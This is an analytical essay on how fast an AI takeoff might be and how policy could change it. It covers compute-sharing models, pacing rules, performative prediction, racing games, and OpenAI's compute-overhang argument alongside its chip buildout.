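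Gan concludes that the accord doesn't slow the race. No other result is possible in his model, because the accord leaves labs free to choose their research shares. More surprisingly, the accord's audits could make takeoff faster even if they improve safety as intended. If they lead every lab to raise its safety spending from 5% to 25% of compute, takeoff becomes less dangerous at any given speed, so racing labs raise their research share from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe still falls, to about 54%, but takeoff shortens to around 16 months.

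Some of this arises because the model assigns no value to serving customers, who would be left with no compute at all. The accord might also work in ways the model omits. An auditor's report could delay a release, and companies that meet regularly to set safety standards might eventually discuss speed, though antitrust law could limit such talks. However, The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that on the day of the signing Trump supported building data centers rapidly despite local objections, which would increase the supply of compute.

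### Four ways to slow the leading companies

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes four policies that would bind every leading American company. The group uses "pacing" to mean deliberately slowing the arrival of AI above a given capability level.

The simplest policy is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models. The government could require companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers, leaving none for training. Even then, some progress would continue, because human researchers could make existing models cheaper to run and companies might stockpile training data for later.

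Compute floors would let research resume. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for transparent safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. The group expects regulators to find it very hard to tell safety research from capability research, so regulators would check only that companies publish the work. A company that used the safety compute for capability research would fund all of that research itself, while its competitors would also benefit from it.

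Instead of the floors, the government could let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The most ambitious policy sets a maximum level of risk, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, and pays outside assessors to estimate the risk. The group considers this the best policy if the government runs it well, but also the most vulnerable to incompetence or political favoritism.

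The group used its own AI Futures Model to project the effects of the floors and the nine-month rule. The group assumed that the floors start at AC and that safety research would advance capabilities as much as devoting another 5% of compute directly to capabilities would. Most of the extra time under the floors comes while capability is relatively low, when extra time is least valuable. The nine-month rule allows faster progress than the floors at first and slower progress later, and it has the largest effect if takeoff would otherwise be fast.

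Gan's equation helps explain these patterns. With 10% of compute effectively going to research, takeoff lasts about 28 months instead of 18, and more than nine of the ten extra months fall in the first half of the capability scale. By the second half, compute has grown so much and the models help so much with research that even a small share of compute produces rapid progress. Without the spillover from safety research, takeoff would last about 33 months.

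The nine-month rule weakens the feedback loop itself. Nine months into a full-speed takeoff, the newest model makes research about 1.5 times as fast as the Automated Coder did, and at 18 months it makes research ten times as fast. A lab that suddenly had to use its nine-month-old model would lose about a third of its research speed at month 9 and about 85% at month 18. Under a standing rule the gap would be smaller, since the newest model would be less advanced. Someone who doubts that takeoff will be fast can support this rule without expecting to lose much, because in a slow takeoff a nine-month-old model would be nearly as good as a new one.

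Starting such rules before AC would mostly delay AC, with a smaller effect on the length of takeoff. The group also estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the US halted, so American companies couldn't follow the rules alone for long.

### Could policy stop the feedback loop?

These policies slow the loop without changing whether it keeps accelerating. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) examines when acceleration can continue with compute and the number of human researchers held fixed. He objects to the usual practice of adding up researchers as though quality and quantity were interchangeable. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

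Tadepalli instead treats research as a range of tasks that all have to get done. He defines capability as the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as how much research AI produces per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same compute is spread over more tasks, and the number of automated researchers never grows. Self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve faster than ideas get harder to find.

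He measures each with a returns ratio, the number of times the quantity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. For capability, the quantity is the most research that people could do with unlimited AI help on the automated tasks. Acceleration requires both ratios to be above 1.

For efficiency, he divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research labor and gets 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, he starts from METR's time horizons. Given the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs humans, which gives a ratio of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. METR has since reported a shorter doubling time than the 131 days he used, which would raise the capability ratio but leave efficiency as the bottleneck.

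Both ratios exceed 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the input distributions to span the published evidence. The result does show that the central estimate is close to the threshold for an explosion. Efficiency is the lower of the two ratios in 80% of the simulations, and lowering it by about 6% from the central estimate would prevent an explosion in the model. He therefore suggests that a government trying to slow AI should concentrate on efficiency.

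It isn't obvious how a government would do this. Cutting research budgets wouldn't be enough, because the ratio compares progress with effort and stays the same if both slow in proportion. The government would have to make each unit of research yield smaller efficiency gains, perhaps by keeping new efficiency methods out of the AI systems that do research. It would also need to know the true ratio, because the required cut is about 60% at the top of his interval and zero for any value below 1. The underlying estimates of annual efficiency progress differ by a factor of more than ten.

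The model also omits experiments' need for compute, which might stop an explosion even when both conditions hold. AI never fully automates research in the model, so the model doesn't cover what happens after full automation.

### How far to trust the 69 months

Gan's comparison takes the 18 months as an input, along with the 75% probability of catastrophe and a 40% probability under the risk limit. These figures come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed. Gan then assumed that racing labs put 50% of their compute into research, and calculated how much they would have to value a head start for this to be their best choice. The model therefore assumes rather than predicts that labs will race at this speed, and estimates how much they would slow down under other arrangements.

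This procedure also attributes to the contest whatever the other factors don't explain. Discounting and uncounted danger explain 0.75 percentage points of the 8.3% a month, so the other 7.5 are attributed to the prize. If labs are hurrying for some other reason, such as pressure from investors or a founder's ambition, the estimate of the prize's effect includes that too. A common rule might still overcome such motives, but removing the commercial prize wouldn't.

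The fit fails when a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because no value for the head start then makes 50% research the best choice. A short takeoff packs the same danger into fewer months, which makes getting through them quickly more attractive. The AI Futures Model's published medians for this stretch range from 9 to 18 months, so the fit fails for some of them. As an alternative, Gan keeps the value of a head start from the 18-month case. With that value, if full speed would take 9 months, racing labs raise their research to 95% and finish in 7 months, while labs under a common rule take 63. If full speed would take 36 months, racing labs take 39 months and labs under a common rule take 84.

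A fourfold difference in the technology changes the length of takeoff under a common rule by only a third. Labs that follow the rule are mostly waiting for safety knowledge to build up, which happens at about the same monthly rate in each case. The productivity of safety research is therefore the most important unknown behind the 69-month figure. If safety research produced no knowledge, extra months would only add exposure to danger, and labs in the model would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

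The level of danger matters almost as much. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule raises research to 0.72% of compute, and takeoff lasts about 48 months instead of 69. If that probability is below about 12%, the fit fails again, because labs would race at least this hard even with no prize.

The calculation leaves out both the labs' income during takeoff and the benefits to people who use their models, so the labs lose only 3% a year by waiting. An AI company with large debts and a data center to pay for would be in more of a hurry, and patients waiting for a new drug might be too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* does count services to customers. In one of its policies, labs spend the first months on safety research alone and then follow the full-speed path, finishing no more than a year late. The probability of catastrophe falls to 8%, compared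 with 47% under the common rule, which has the same limit on delay but keeps safety at its usual 5% of compute. How labs use a year of delay can matter more than whether they get a second year. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services, and all of it over the first two.

### What a sceptic can still hold

Someone who thinks technology sets the speed of takeoff can accept nearly all of this. Gan's takeoff time falls only from about 22 months to 15 as the share of compute used for research rises from 25% to 95%, and ordinary changes in company strategy or regulation would probably keep the share within that range. Technical uncertainty is much wider: the 90th percentiles of the AI Futures Project's forecasts for the same stretch run from 3.6 to 15.5 years. So a forecaster who wants to know whether takeoff will take one year or ten should still focus mostly on the technology.

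The feedback loop may also be weaker than the models assume. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that there is empirical support for rapid progress toward fully automated AI research, but find it less clear how much this would speed up capabilities. Tadepalli's estimates are consistent with a loop that fades by itself. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe near 5%, the low end of the medians in surveys of AI researchers, will see little reason for anyone to slow down. At that level, the value of a month for racing labs is 0.31%, slightly more than the 0.25% they gain by finishing sooner, so even a common rule would change their pace only modestly.

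The claim that a binding limit on research would make no difference is harder to defend. If x is close to zero in Gan's equation, so is progress, however strong the feedback loop. A sceptic's best reply is that x never gets that low, because other research also advances capabilities. The AI Futures Project assumed that spending 25% of a company's compute on safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending 5% on them directly. At the same ratio, Gan's labs, which spend 5% on safety, would get the equivalent of 1%. Takeoff would then last at most about 46 months if compute kept doubling every six months, and no rule on research shares alone could extend it to 69 months.

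## How can a plan undermine the forecast it rests on?

Companies and governments can change how long takeoff lasts, so a plan that changes their behavior can change it too. If a planner chose the plan because of a forecast, the plan may make that forecast wrong. This happens in four steps:

1. A forecaster estimates how long takeoff will last if developers keep behaving as they do now.
2. A planner takes the estimate as given and chooses the plan that would be best if it were true.
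3. People carry out the plan, and competitors, investors and other governments respond.
4. Takeoff now has a different length, so the planner has chosen the best plan for a takeoff that won't happen.

Suppose a government reads a forecast that takeoff will last three years. It decides it has time to spare, so it subsidizes new data centers and starts setting up a safety institute that will open in month 20 of takeoff. The extra compute shortens takeoff to 16 months, and the institute opens four months too late. The forecast may still have been right about how long takeoff would have lasted without the subsidies.

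A plan is *self-consistent* if the forecast it rests on remains true after people have carried out the plan and others have responded to it. To test this, the planner estimates the length of takeoff again, assuming the plan is in force, and compares the result with the original forecast. Predicting the responses is usually the hard part. For example, a subsidy in one country might lead a rival to offer its own.

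A plan can be good even if it makes its own forecast false. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures and then looks wrong because the measures worked. A takeoff warning that frightened governments into a treaty would look wrong for the same reason. The safety institute's case is different because its plan depended on the forecast being true.

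A plan can also make a bad forecast come true. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the borrower defaults, the bank's records will support its forecast, even if the borrower would have repaid a loan at a lower rate. The bank's plan and forecast are consistent with each other, but the bank and the borrower might both have done better with a different plan.

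Technology forecasts can also come true this way. Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, became a target for the chip industry. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every firm knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with that pace. A forecast of fast takeoff could similarly persuade investors to pay for the chips that make takeoff fast.

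### A worked example

An invented case shows how to find a forecast that remains true. Let x be how hard developers push, from 0 (holding back) to 1 (pushing as hard as they can), and suppose that takeoff lasts

T = 36 − 20x months

The planners believe that a longer takeoff leaves more time to correct mistakes, so they encourage developers to push harder when they expect a longer one. Given a forecast of T months, their plan is

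x = (T − 12) / 24

with no push at all if the forecast is below 12 months. Developers are currently holding back, so the first forecast is 36 months. The table follows what happens if the planners act on each forecast and the forecaster then adopts the result as the next one. The last row starts from the forecast that remains true.

| Forecast | Push under the plan | Resulting takeoff |
|---|---|---|
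| 36 months | 1 | 16 months |
| 16 months | 0.17 | 32.7 months |
| 32.7 months | 0.86 | 18.8 months |
| 18.8 months | 0.28 | 30.4 months |
| 25.1 months | 0.55 | 25.1 months |

To find the last row directly, substitute the plan into the first equation:

T = 36 − (5/6)(T − 12)

This gives T = 276/11, or about 25.1 months, with x at about 0.55. If the planners expect a takeoff of 25.1 months, they choose a push that produces a takeoff of that length.

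Repeatedly revising the forecast also leads to this answer, but slowly. Each revision overshoots and shrinks the error by only a sixth, so it takes 14 revisions to get within a month of the answer. Takeoff happens once, so the forecaster has to do these revisions on paper before anyone acts.

Now suppose the planners follow an all-or-nothing rule, under which developers push fully if the forecast is at least 24 months and hold back otherwise. Any forecast of 24 months or more then leads to a takeoff of 16 months, and any shorter forecast leads to one of 36 months. No forecast can be correct under this rule, however well the forecaster understands the technology.

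The rule fails because one small change in the forecast makes every developer switch at once. If many developers each had a different all-or-nothing threshold, spread evenly between 12 and 36 months, their combined push would follow the original gradual plan, and the forecast of 25.1 months would work again. A government deciding whether to sign a treaty is closer to the single-threshold case. It could avoid the problem by considering intermediate measures, such as a partial limit on research compute.

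### Public predictions that stay true

*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces concern about this problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory. In 1928 he argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economic activity it was meant to predict, and would therefore be wrong.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that this doesn't follow. They distinguished a private prediction, which has no effect on events, from a public one, which people hear and respond to. Let P be the public prediction and R(P) the outcome when people have heard it. A correct public prediction is one for which

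P = R(P)

They proved that such a prediction exists if the outcome stays within fixed bounds and R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the prediction never makes the outcome jump. Herbert Simon reached the same result for election forecasts in the same year. He considered voters who join the side a poll shows winning, or rally to the side it shows losing.

In the worked example, a forecast of 12 months leads to a takeoff of 36 months, which is longer than forecast, and a forecast of 36 months leads to a takeoff of 16 months, which is shorter. If the outcome changes continuously as the forecast rises from 12 to 36 months, some forecast in between must match the outcome it leads to. Under the all-or-nothing rule, no forecast matches its outcome, because the outcome drops from 36 months to 16 at the threshold.

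The theorem doesn't guarantee that a forecaster will reach this point by trial and error. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani corrected a philosopher who had read it that way. Suppose that in the worked example a full push shortens takeoff by 30 months instead of 20. A forecast of 36 months then leads to a takeoff of 6 months, and a forecast of 6 leads back to 36, so the revisions alternate forever even though a forecast of 22.7 months would come true. Perdomo and colleagues proved a related result for machine learning, that repeated revision converges if outcomes don't react too strongly to the predictions.

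Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster also has to know how far people will believe the forecast. In the original example, suppose the planners started out expecting 36 months and move only halfway toward the published forecast. If the forecaster publishes 25.1 months, the planners expect about 30.5 and encourage a harder push, and takeoff lasts 20.5 months. The forecaster would now have to publish 21.9 months for the forecast to come true. This is a serious difficulty for AI, because a forecaster can't easily tell how many officials believe a takeoff forecast, or how strongly.

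Later economists disagreed about how often a correct prediction exists. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that one may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) argued that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases where a public prediction would defeat itself.

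Randomizing the forecast can partly get around jumps. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that a forecaster who sometimes picks among predictions at random can match outcomes on average even when people's responses are discontinuous. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the forecaster could announce 24 months with 60% probability and a figure just below 24 otherwise. Takeoff would then last 24 months on average, as announced, but it would last either 16 or 36 months in any one case. Accuracy on average might be enough for a bank that makes thousands of loans, but it is not much use for a takeoff that happens once.

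### Policy advice drawn from past behavior

A plan can undermine the forecast it rests on even if the forecast isn't public. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) objected to a common way of using economic models. Several leading models contained a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment, and some economists used them to argue that permanently higher inflation would keep unemployment low.

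Lucas gave an example of how the data could mislead. When prices rise unexpectedly, each supplier partly mistakes the general increase for higher demand for its own product, and produces more. As long as average inflation is steady, the records show a reliable link between inflation and output. If the government then raises inflation permanently, suppliers come to expect it and output returns to its old level, because the link depended on the policy that the government abandoned.

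His general argument is that economic models describe people's decisions, and people decide differently when policy changes, so a change in policy also changes the model. A model can therefore forecast the next few quarters well and still be useless for comparing policies. METR's time-horizon trend may likewise predict the next six months very well, but a government could learn little from that success about what would happen after it limited compute or started a crash program.

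This criticism applies more to the decisions in a takeoff model, such as how companies divide their compute, than to the technology. A planner can change the decisions and keep the technology fixed in a model that separates the two, such as Gan's takeoff equation, but not in a simple trend line, which combines them. Frequent revisions to a forecast also don't show whether the decisions or the technology changed. Lucas accepted that some of the drift in economic models came from technology rather than from people adapting to policy.

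His remedy was to compare rules that the government announces and the public understands, because people's responses are easier to predict when they know what to expect. By this reasoning, forecasters should find it easier to estimate the effect of a standing policy, such as the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule for research models, than the effect of a series of surprise interventions.

Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* discusses work by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showing that Lucas's criticism also applies to this remedy. Grossman distinguishes counterfactuals about what would happen under a given policy from forecasts of which policy the government will choose. Companies care about both. A company deciding whether to build a data center will consider the chance that the next government repeals the nine-month rule, so the rule's effect depends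 partly on how long people expect it to last.

### A stable outcome can be a bad one

Perdomo and colleagues brought these ideas into machine learning, where a model's predictions can change the data that its developers later use to judge it. They call a prediction rule *performatively stable* if no alternative would do better on the data that the rule itself produces. A rule is *performatively optimal* if no alternative would do better when each rule is judged on the data it produces itself. Neither property implies the other.

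They illustrate the difference with a coin whose odds depend on the forecast. In a simplified version, a forecaster announces a probability of heads of 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is then

0.5 + μ + εθ

Here μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the forecast's effect. In this example, both are 0.2. The stable choice of θ is μ/(1 − ε), or 0.25, so the forecaster announces 75% and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal choice is μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33, so the forecaster announces 83% and the coin lands heads 77% of the time.

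The announcement of 83% is inaccurate but has a lower average squared error, because it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. A planner would presumably judge outcomes by their safety and benefits, not by how predictable takeoff is. The distinction still applies, because a planner who compares plans only under the conditions the current plan has created may miss a better one.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data people see at a stable point never challenge their beliefs. In some examples in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), methods for finding a stable point lead to the worst available outcome. Perdomo's 2025 paper shows that a forecast can match outcomes perfectly and still be the worst one available when each forecast is judged by the outcomes it would cause.

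Racing could be such an outcome. Some people already cite forecasts of AGI as a reason to race. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the leaders of the most influential AI companies expect AGI or something similar soon, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both argue that democracies need to develop it before authoritarian states do. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns the United States against provoking a race that all of humanity could lose. If China responded to an American program by speeding up, Americans would see their forecast of a race confirmed, whether or not China would have raced anyway.

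A simple game shows how two countries could get stuck racing when both would do better by holding back. Suppose each gets 4 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each country does best by matching the other's choice, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. Game theorists call this an Assurance Game.

Palacio-Vera uses a larger version of the game to describe bank runs, in which people do whatever they expect others to do. If everyone believes the forecaster, a forecast of either a run or calm can come true. In the two-country game, a credible forecast that both sides will hold back could likewise be enough to end the race.

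If the reward for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual racing is then the only stable outcome, although both countries would prefer the 4 points they each get from mutual restraint to the 1 they get from racing. A forecast of mutual restraint would defeat itself, because a country that believed the forecast would race to get 5 points. A treaty that reliably took 2 points from any country that raced would make restraint the better choice in every case.

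The two games call for different plans, but a country that has only seen its rival race can't tell which game it is in. Gan's model is closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because labs that would all gain from a common rule still race without one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) argues more optimistically that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Nobody knows the real payoffs, which depend heavily on how likely each government thinks a catastrophe is.

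### When a plan can safely ignore its effect on the forecast

Someone with little influence over takeoff can usually treat the forecast as fixed. *Performative Power* (2022) finds that a firm with little ability to steer its users can't do better than fit its predictions to the data it observes, much as a small seller has to accept the market price. In the worked example, a developer responsible for a fiftieth of the total push can change the length of takeoff by at most 0.4 months, which is too little to plan around. But fifty such developers acting on the same forecast can together change takeoff by 20 months, so anyone advising all of them needs to account for the effect.

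Even a large effect on the forecast may not matter if the plan is still the best one under the revised forecast. Suppose a government funds a 24-month safety program because it expects takeoff to last 36 months, and the program's published results help developers enough to shorten takeoff to 30 months. The original forecast is wrong, but the program still finishes six months before takeoff ends. Once the government revises its forecast to 30 months, the forecast accounts for the program's effect and still supports the plan.

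The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models, makes a broader claim of this kind in *Enough about AI timelines*. She argues that her proposal holds up whatever the timeline, and that a plan which depends on every small update to a forecast is "probably too finicky to be working on in the first place". This is a good reason not to revise a campaign each time a forecast moves by six months. A large change could still affect how she pursues the pause, even if the goal stays the same. With five years, a campaign can build a mass movement, but with three months it would probably do better to concentrate on the few officials who could order a pause.

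## Does building AGI sooner make takeoff slower?

In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* made a case for building AGI sooner that rested on a forecast of takeoff speed. It argued that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe. Of the four combinations of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff, many people at OpenAI considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest. They thought that early AGI would make coordination easier and would probably bring a slower takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang", as quoted in the forum post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*.

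A compute overhang is existing compute that developers could quickly redirect to AI development, which could make capability jump. If AGI arrives while chips are scarce, its developers can't immediately train a far larger successor or run millions of copies as researchers. They might be able to do both if it arrives after ten more years of chip-making.

Hadshar and Lintz, in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, tried to state the argument as strongly as they could, although neither of them fully accepts it. With its unstated step filled in, it runs as follows:

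1. A slow takeoff is safer than a fast one.
2. The supply of compute grows at about the same pace whether or not OpenAI hurries.
3. If AGI arrives sooner, it therefore arrives when there is less spare compute.
4. Less spare compute makes takeoff slower.
5. A month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, so losing some earlier months is a fair price.

Hadshar and Lintz defend the last step by pointing out that safety researchers could then experiment on very powerful systems, and that governments tend to regulate in response to what they have seen. They agree that long timelines with a slow takeoff would be better still, if that combination were achievable.

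The plan relies on the forecast in the second step, that compute grows at a pace the plan doesn't affect. Hadshar and Lintz come close to saying so in a footnote, warning that the overhang might not be smaller now than later if the race intensifies.

### Altman's chip plans

A year after OpenAI's post, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* that this would create the overhang Altman had said he worried about. Lovely didn't expect him to raise the full sum, but even 1% of it would nearly have doubled the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. Lovely wanted Altman to say so if he had changed his mind about overhangs.

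OpenAI has since bought compute on a scale that makes the objection more pressing. Its capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, according to *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by its chief financial officer (Friar, 2026). In April 2026, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* announced that it had already secured the 10 gigawatts of American capacity it had promised by 2029, more than 3 of those in the previous 90 days. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) clarified that these were signed contracts rather than working data centers. In August, OpenAI agreed to take about 8 gigawatts at a single campus in Ohio, according to *OpenAI joins PORTS-Pike project* (2026). Converge Digest (2026) reported that OpenAI is aiming for 30 gigawatts by 2030.

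The spending plans have grown too. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors it would spend around $600 billion on compute by 2030. A company presentation from July put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion, though Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautioned that the figures may not cover the same things. In November an analyst at the brokerage Bernstein added up OpenAI's disclosed contracts and got $614 billion by 2030, according to Yang Liang (2026) on the Chinese news site DoNews. His total assumes that every project goes ahead on time, but The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal years ahead of schedule* lists a rejected expansion in Texas, a paused project in Britain and an abandoned site in Norway.

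OpenAI could answer that somebody else would have bought the chips, which is probably right in the short run. Nvidia's chief executive says the supply chain can meet only about 70% of demand, according to Bao Yilong and Zhang Yaqi (2026) on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, so someone else would quickly buy any chip OpenAI turned down. Over several years the answer is weaker, because large orders persuade suppliers to expand. The Ohio campus comes with a new $33 billion power plant, and Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reported that Nvidia agreed to cover losses of up to $105 billion if the owner has to sell the site. It's hard to see who would have built all this without a customer like OpenAI.

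### Will the chips be waiting?

Some readers of Lovely's essay replied that building chips early makes takeoff slower. They drew on Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to transform the economy gradually. In his view, AI becomes very valuable well before AGI, so investors put trillions of dollars into it early. By the time AGI arrives, companies have already bought the available chips and tried the obvious ways of using them, so nobody can suddenly multiply the compute behind a new idea.

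These readers think the dangerous case is one where people neglect AI while computing gets cheaper. If the price of compute halved every two and a half years for 20 years, $7 trillion worth of chips would cost about $27 billion. One company could then buy, for a single experiment, as much compute as would have required a global investment program two decades earlier.

Lovely's defenders answered that the way to avoid a stockpile of chips is to make fewer. One engineer replied that chips designed for today's AI might be useless for a very different kind of AI, but that chip factories will switch to making whatever sells.

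Both sides accept that a large stock of spare compute at the start of takeoff would be dangerous. They disagree about whether the chips companies build now will already have contributed to AI progress by then or will still be spare.

At present, companies use chips as fast as they can get them. In September 2026, as Bao and Zhang noted, an unnamed source told *The New York Times* that OpenAI still felt very short of compute. That supports Christiano's picture, but chips already in use can still be part of an overhang, because companies can quickly switch them from serving customers to running automated researchers. In Gan's model, moving all the customers' compute to research shortens an 18-month takeoff by just over three months, so there is some room for a jump even when every chip is in use, though not an enormous one.

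Many of the chips under contract may come online only after takeoff has begun. The first 800 megawatts in Ohio should come online in 2028, according to Deutscher, and construction runs through 2032. Kokotajlo's central estimates put AC around the middle of 2028. If he is right and takeoff lasts 18 months, most of the campus will open during takeoff or after it. The automation of research is already further along than the construction. OpenAI reported record numbers of experiments per researcher in August, according to Fortune (2026), although people still set the priorities and more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks needed human help. Compute that arrives during takeoff never sits idle, but it still speeds up the rest of takeoff.

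### Better algorithms or more chips

Reaching AGI sooner slows takeoff if the company gets there through better algorithms, but speeds it up if the company gets there by buying more compute. Gan's takeoff equation gives a rough estimate of the size of these effects, assuming takeoff requires the same total research in every case. Compute normally quadruples each year, so a company that reaches AC a year early through better algorithms has only a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have had at AC.

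| How the company proceeds | Compute at AC, relative to no hurry | Compute doubles every | Takeoff period |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hurry | 1 | 6 months | 18 months |
| Better algorithms bring AC forward a year | 1/4 | 6 months | 26.6 months |
| The same, but early revenue buys extra chips | 1/2 | 4 months | 18.3 months |
| Faster chip purchases bring AC forward | 1 | 4 months | 15.2 months |

With better algorithms alone, OpenAI's argument works. AC comes twelve months sooner, but the company has so little compute that takeoff lasts almost nine months longer, and TED-AI comes only about three months sooner. Society gives up twelve months before takeoff and gets 8.6 more during it, which is a good trade if a month of takeoff is worth at least 1.4 ordinary months. (One reader of Hadshar and Lintz's post guessed at a worse rate, about three months of takeoff for every six before it.)

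However, nearly eight of the 8.6 extra months fall in the first half of the model's capability scale. Extra time would help most in the second half, when AI is most dangerous and safety researchers would have the most powerful systems to study, but that half lengthens by only about three weeks.

The third case is the one that should worry OpenAI. The company reaches AC a year early, and the money it earns from AC gives it twice the compute it would otherwise have had at that date. If compute then doubles every four months instead of every six, takeoff starts a year sooner but lasts about as long as it would have otherwise. If the company reaches AC early by buying chips, it still needs as much compute as before to get there. Compute is then no scarcer when takeoff starts, and its faster growth makes takeoff shorter.

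The halved compute and the four-month doubling in these calculations are invented. The real effect of early revenue could be smaller, but its direction doesn't depend on these numbers.

### Does an early AGI mean a slow takeoff?

In the AI Futures Project's model, simulations with short timelines were more likely to have fast takeoffs, which seems at first to contradict OpenAI. Of all the simulations from December 2025, 17% had a feedback loop at least as strong as the one behind *AI 2027*, compared with about 35% of those in which AI fully automated coding in 2027.

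The correlation between early AC and fast takeoff comes mostly from the technology. If AI is very good at speeding up research, it brings AC closer and then speeds up everything after it. The forecasters also assumed that an AI that improves quickly at coding will tend to improve quickly at choosing experiments. A company doesn't change either fact by hurrying, so the correlation can't show that hurrying makes takeoff faster. It still matters to anyone preparing for takeoff, because AC arriving next year would be a reason to expect a fast one, contrary to what OpenAI hoped in 2023.

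Kokotajlo had some doubts about the model on this point because he suspected that accumulated compute would make a late takeoff faster. He added that the first methods to reach the threshold would probably waste a lot of compute, so developers could make rapid gains by fixing them.

The user's experiment with slower coding progress counts against him, because delaying AC lengthened takeoff by pushing it into a period of slower compute growth. OpenAI's own targets suggest that such a slowdown is plausible. Its capacity in gigawatts doubled about every seven months between 2023 and 2025, while getting from 1.9 gigawatts to 30 by 2030 would take a doubling only every 15 months or so. (Newer chips do more with each watt, so compute itself would grow faster than this.)

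These results are compatible because the effect of a delay on takeoff speed depends on its cause. If AGI is late because it turned out to be hard, developers needed the additional compute just to reach it, and not much is left over. If people instead chose to wait while chip factories kept running, the additional compute is spare, and Kokotajlo's suspicion applies. In Gan's equation, a year of this kind of waiting would cut takeoff from 18 months to about 11. OpenAI's argument is about delay by choice, while forecasts of when AGI will arrive mostly reflect delay caused by difficulty.

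### Releasing models in order to learn

*Planning for AGI and beyond* also called for OpenAI to release a series of increasingly powerful models and learn from how people use them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company has since moved further in this direction and come to see AGI as the result of many small improvements, with safety lessons coming from the use of current systems.

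The strategy works only if takeoff is slow, because a company needs time to release a model, wait for problems to appear, work out their causes and build the solutions into the next model. If each round takes nine months, an 18-month takeoff allows two rounds and an eight-month takeoff allows none.

Releasing models can also speed up takeoff, because the revenue can pay for more compute and research. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to over $20 billion in 2025, and its compute grew at a similar rate. Friar describes a cycle in which "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation", and in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (August 2026) she again described growth as funding research, infrastructure and safety.

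Serving customers uses compute that could have gone to research, so a release can slow research at first. Two hypothetical labs start with equal compute. One keeps all of it for research, and its compute doubles every year. The other gives half to customers, whose payments let its compute double every six months. The second lab starts with half as much research compute, catches up after a year, and has twice as much after two. Revenue affects OpenAI's compute less directly. The July presentation projects that from 2026 to 2030 the company will spend $278 billion more than it takes in, so partners and investors have to cover the difference. They are presumably willing to because the number of customers keeps growing.

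Competitors also learn from a popular release what is possible and what it might earn. One commenter on OpenAI's 2023 post thought that ChatGPT had massively accelerated the race. OpenAI had already listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that could lead it to change its plans for releasing models, but it gave no test for deciding when to change them.

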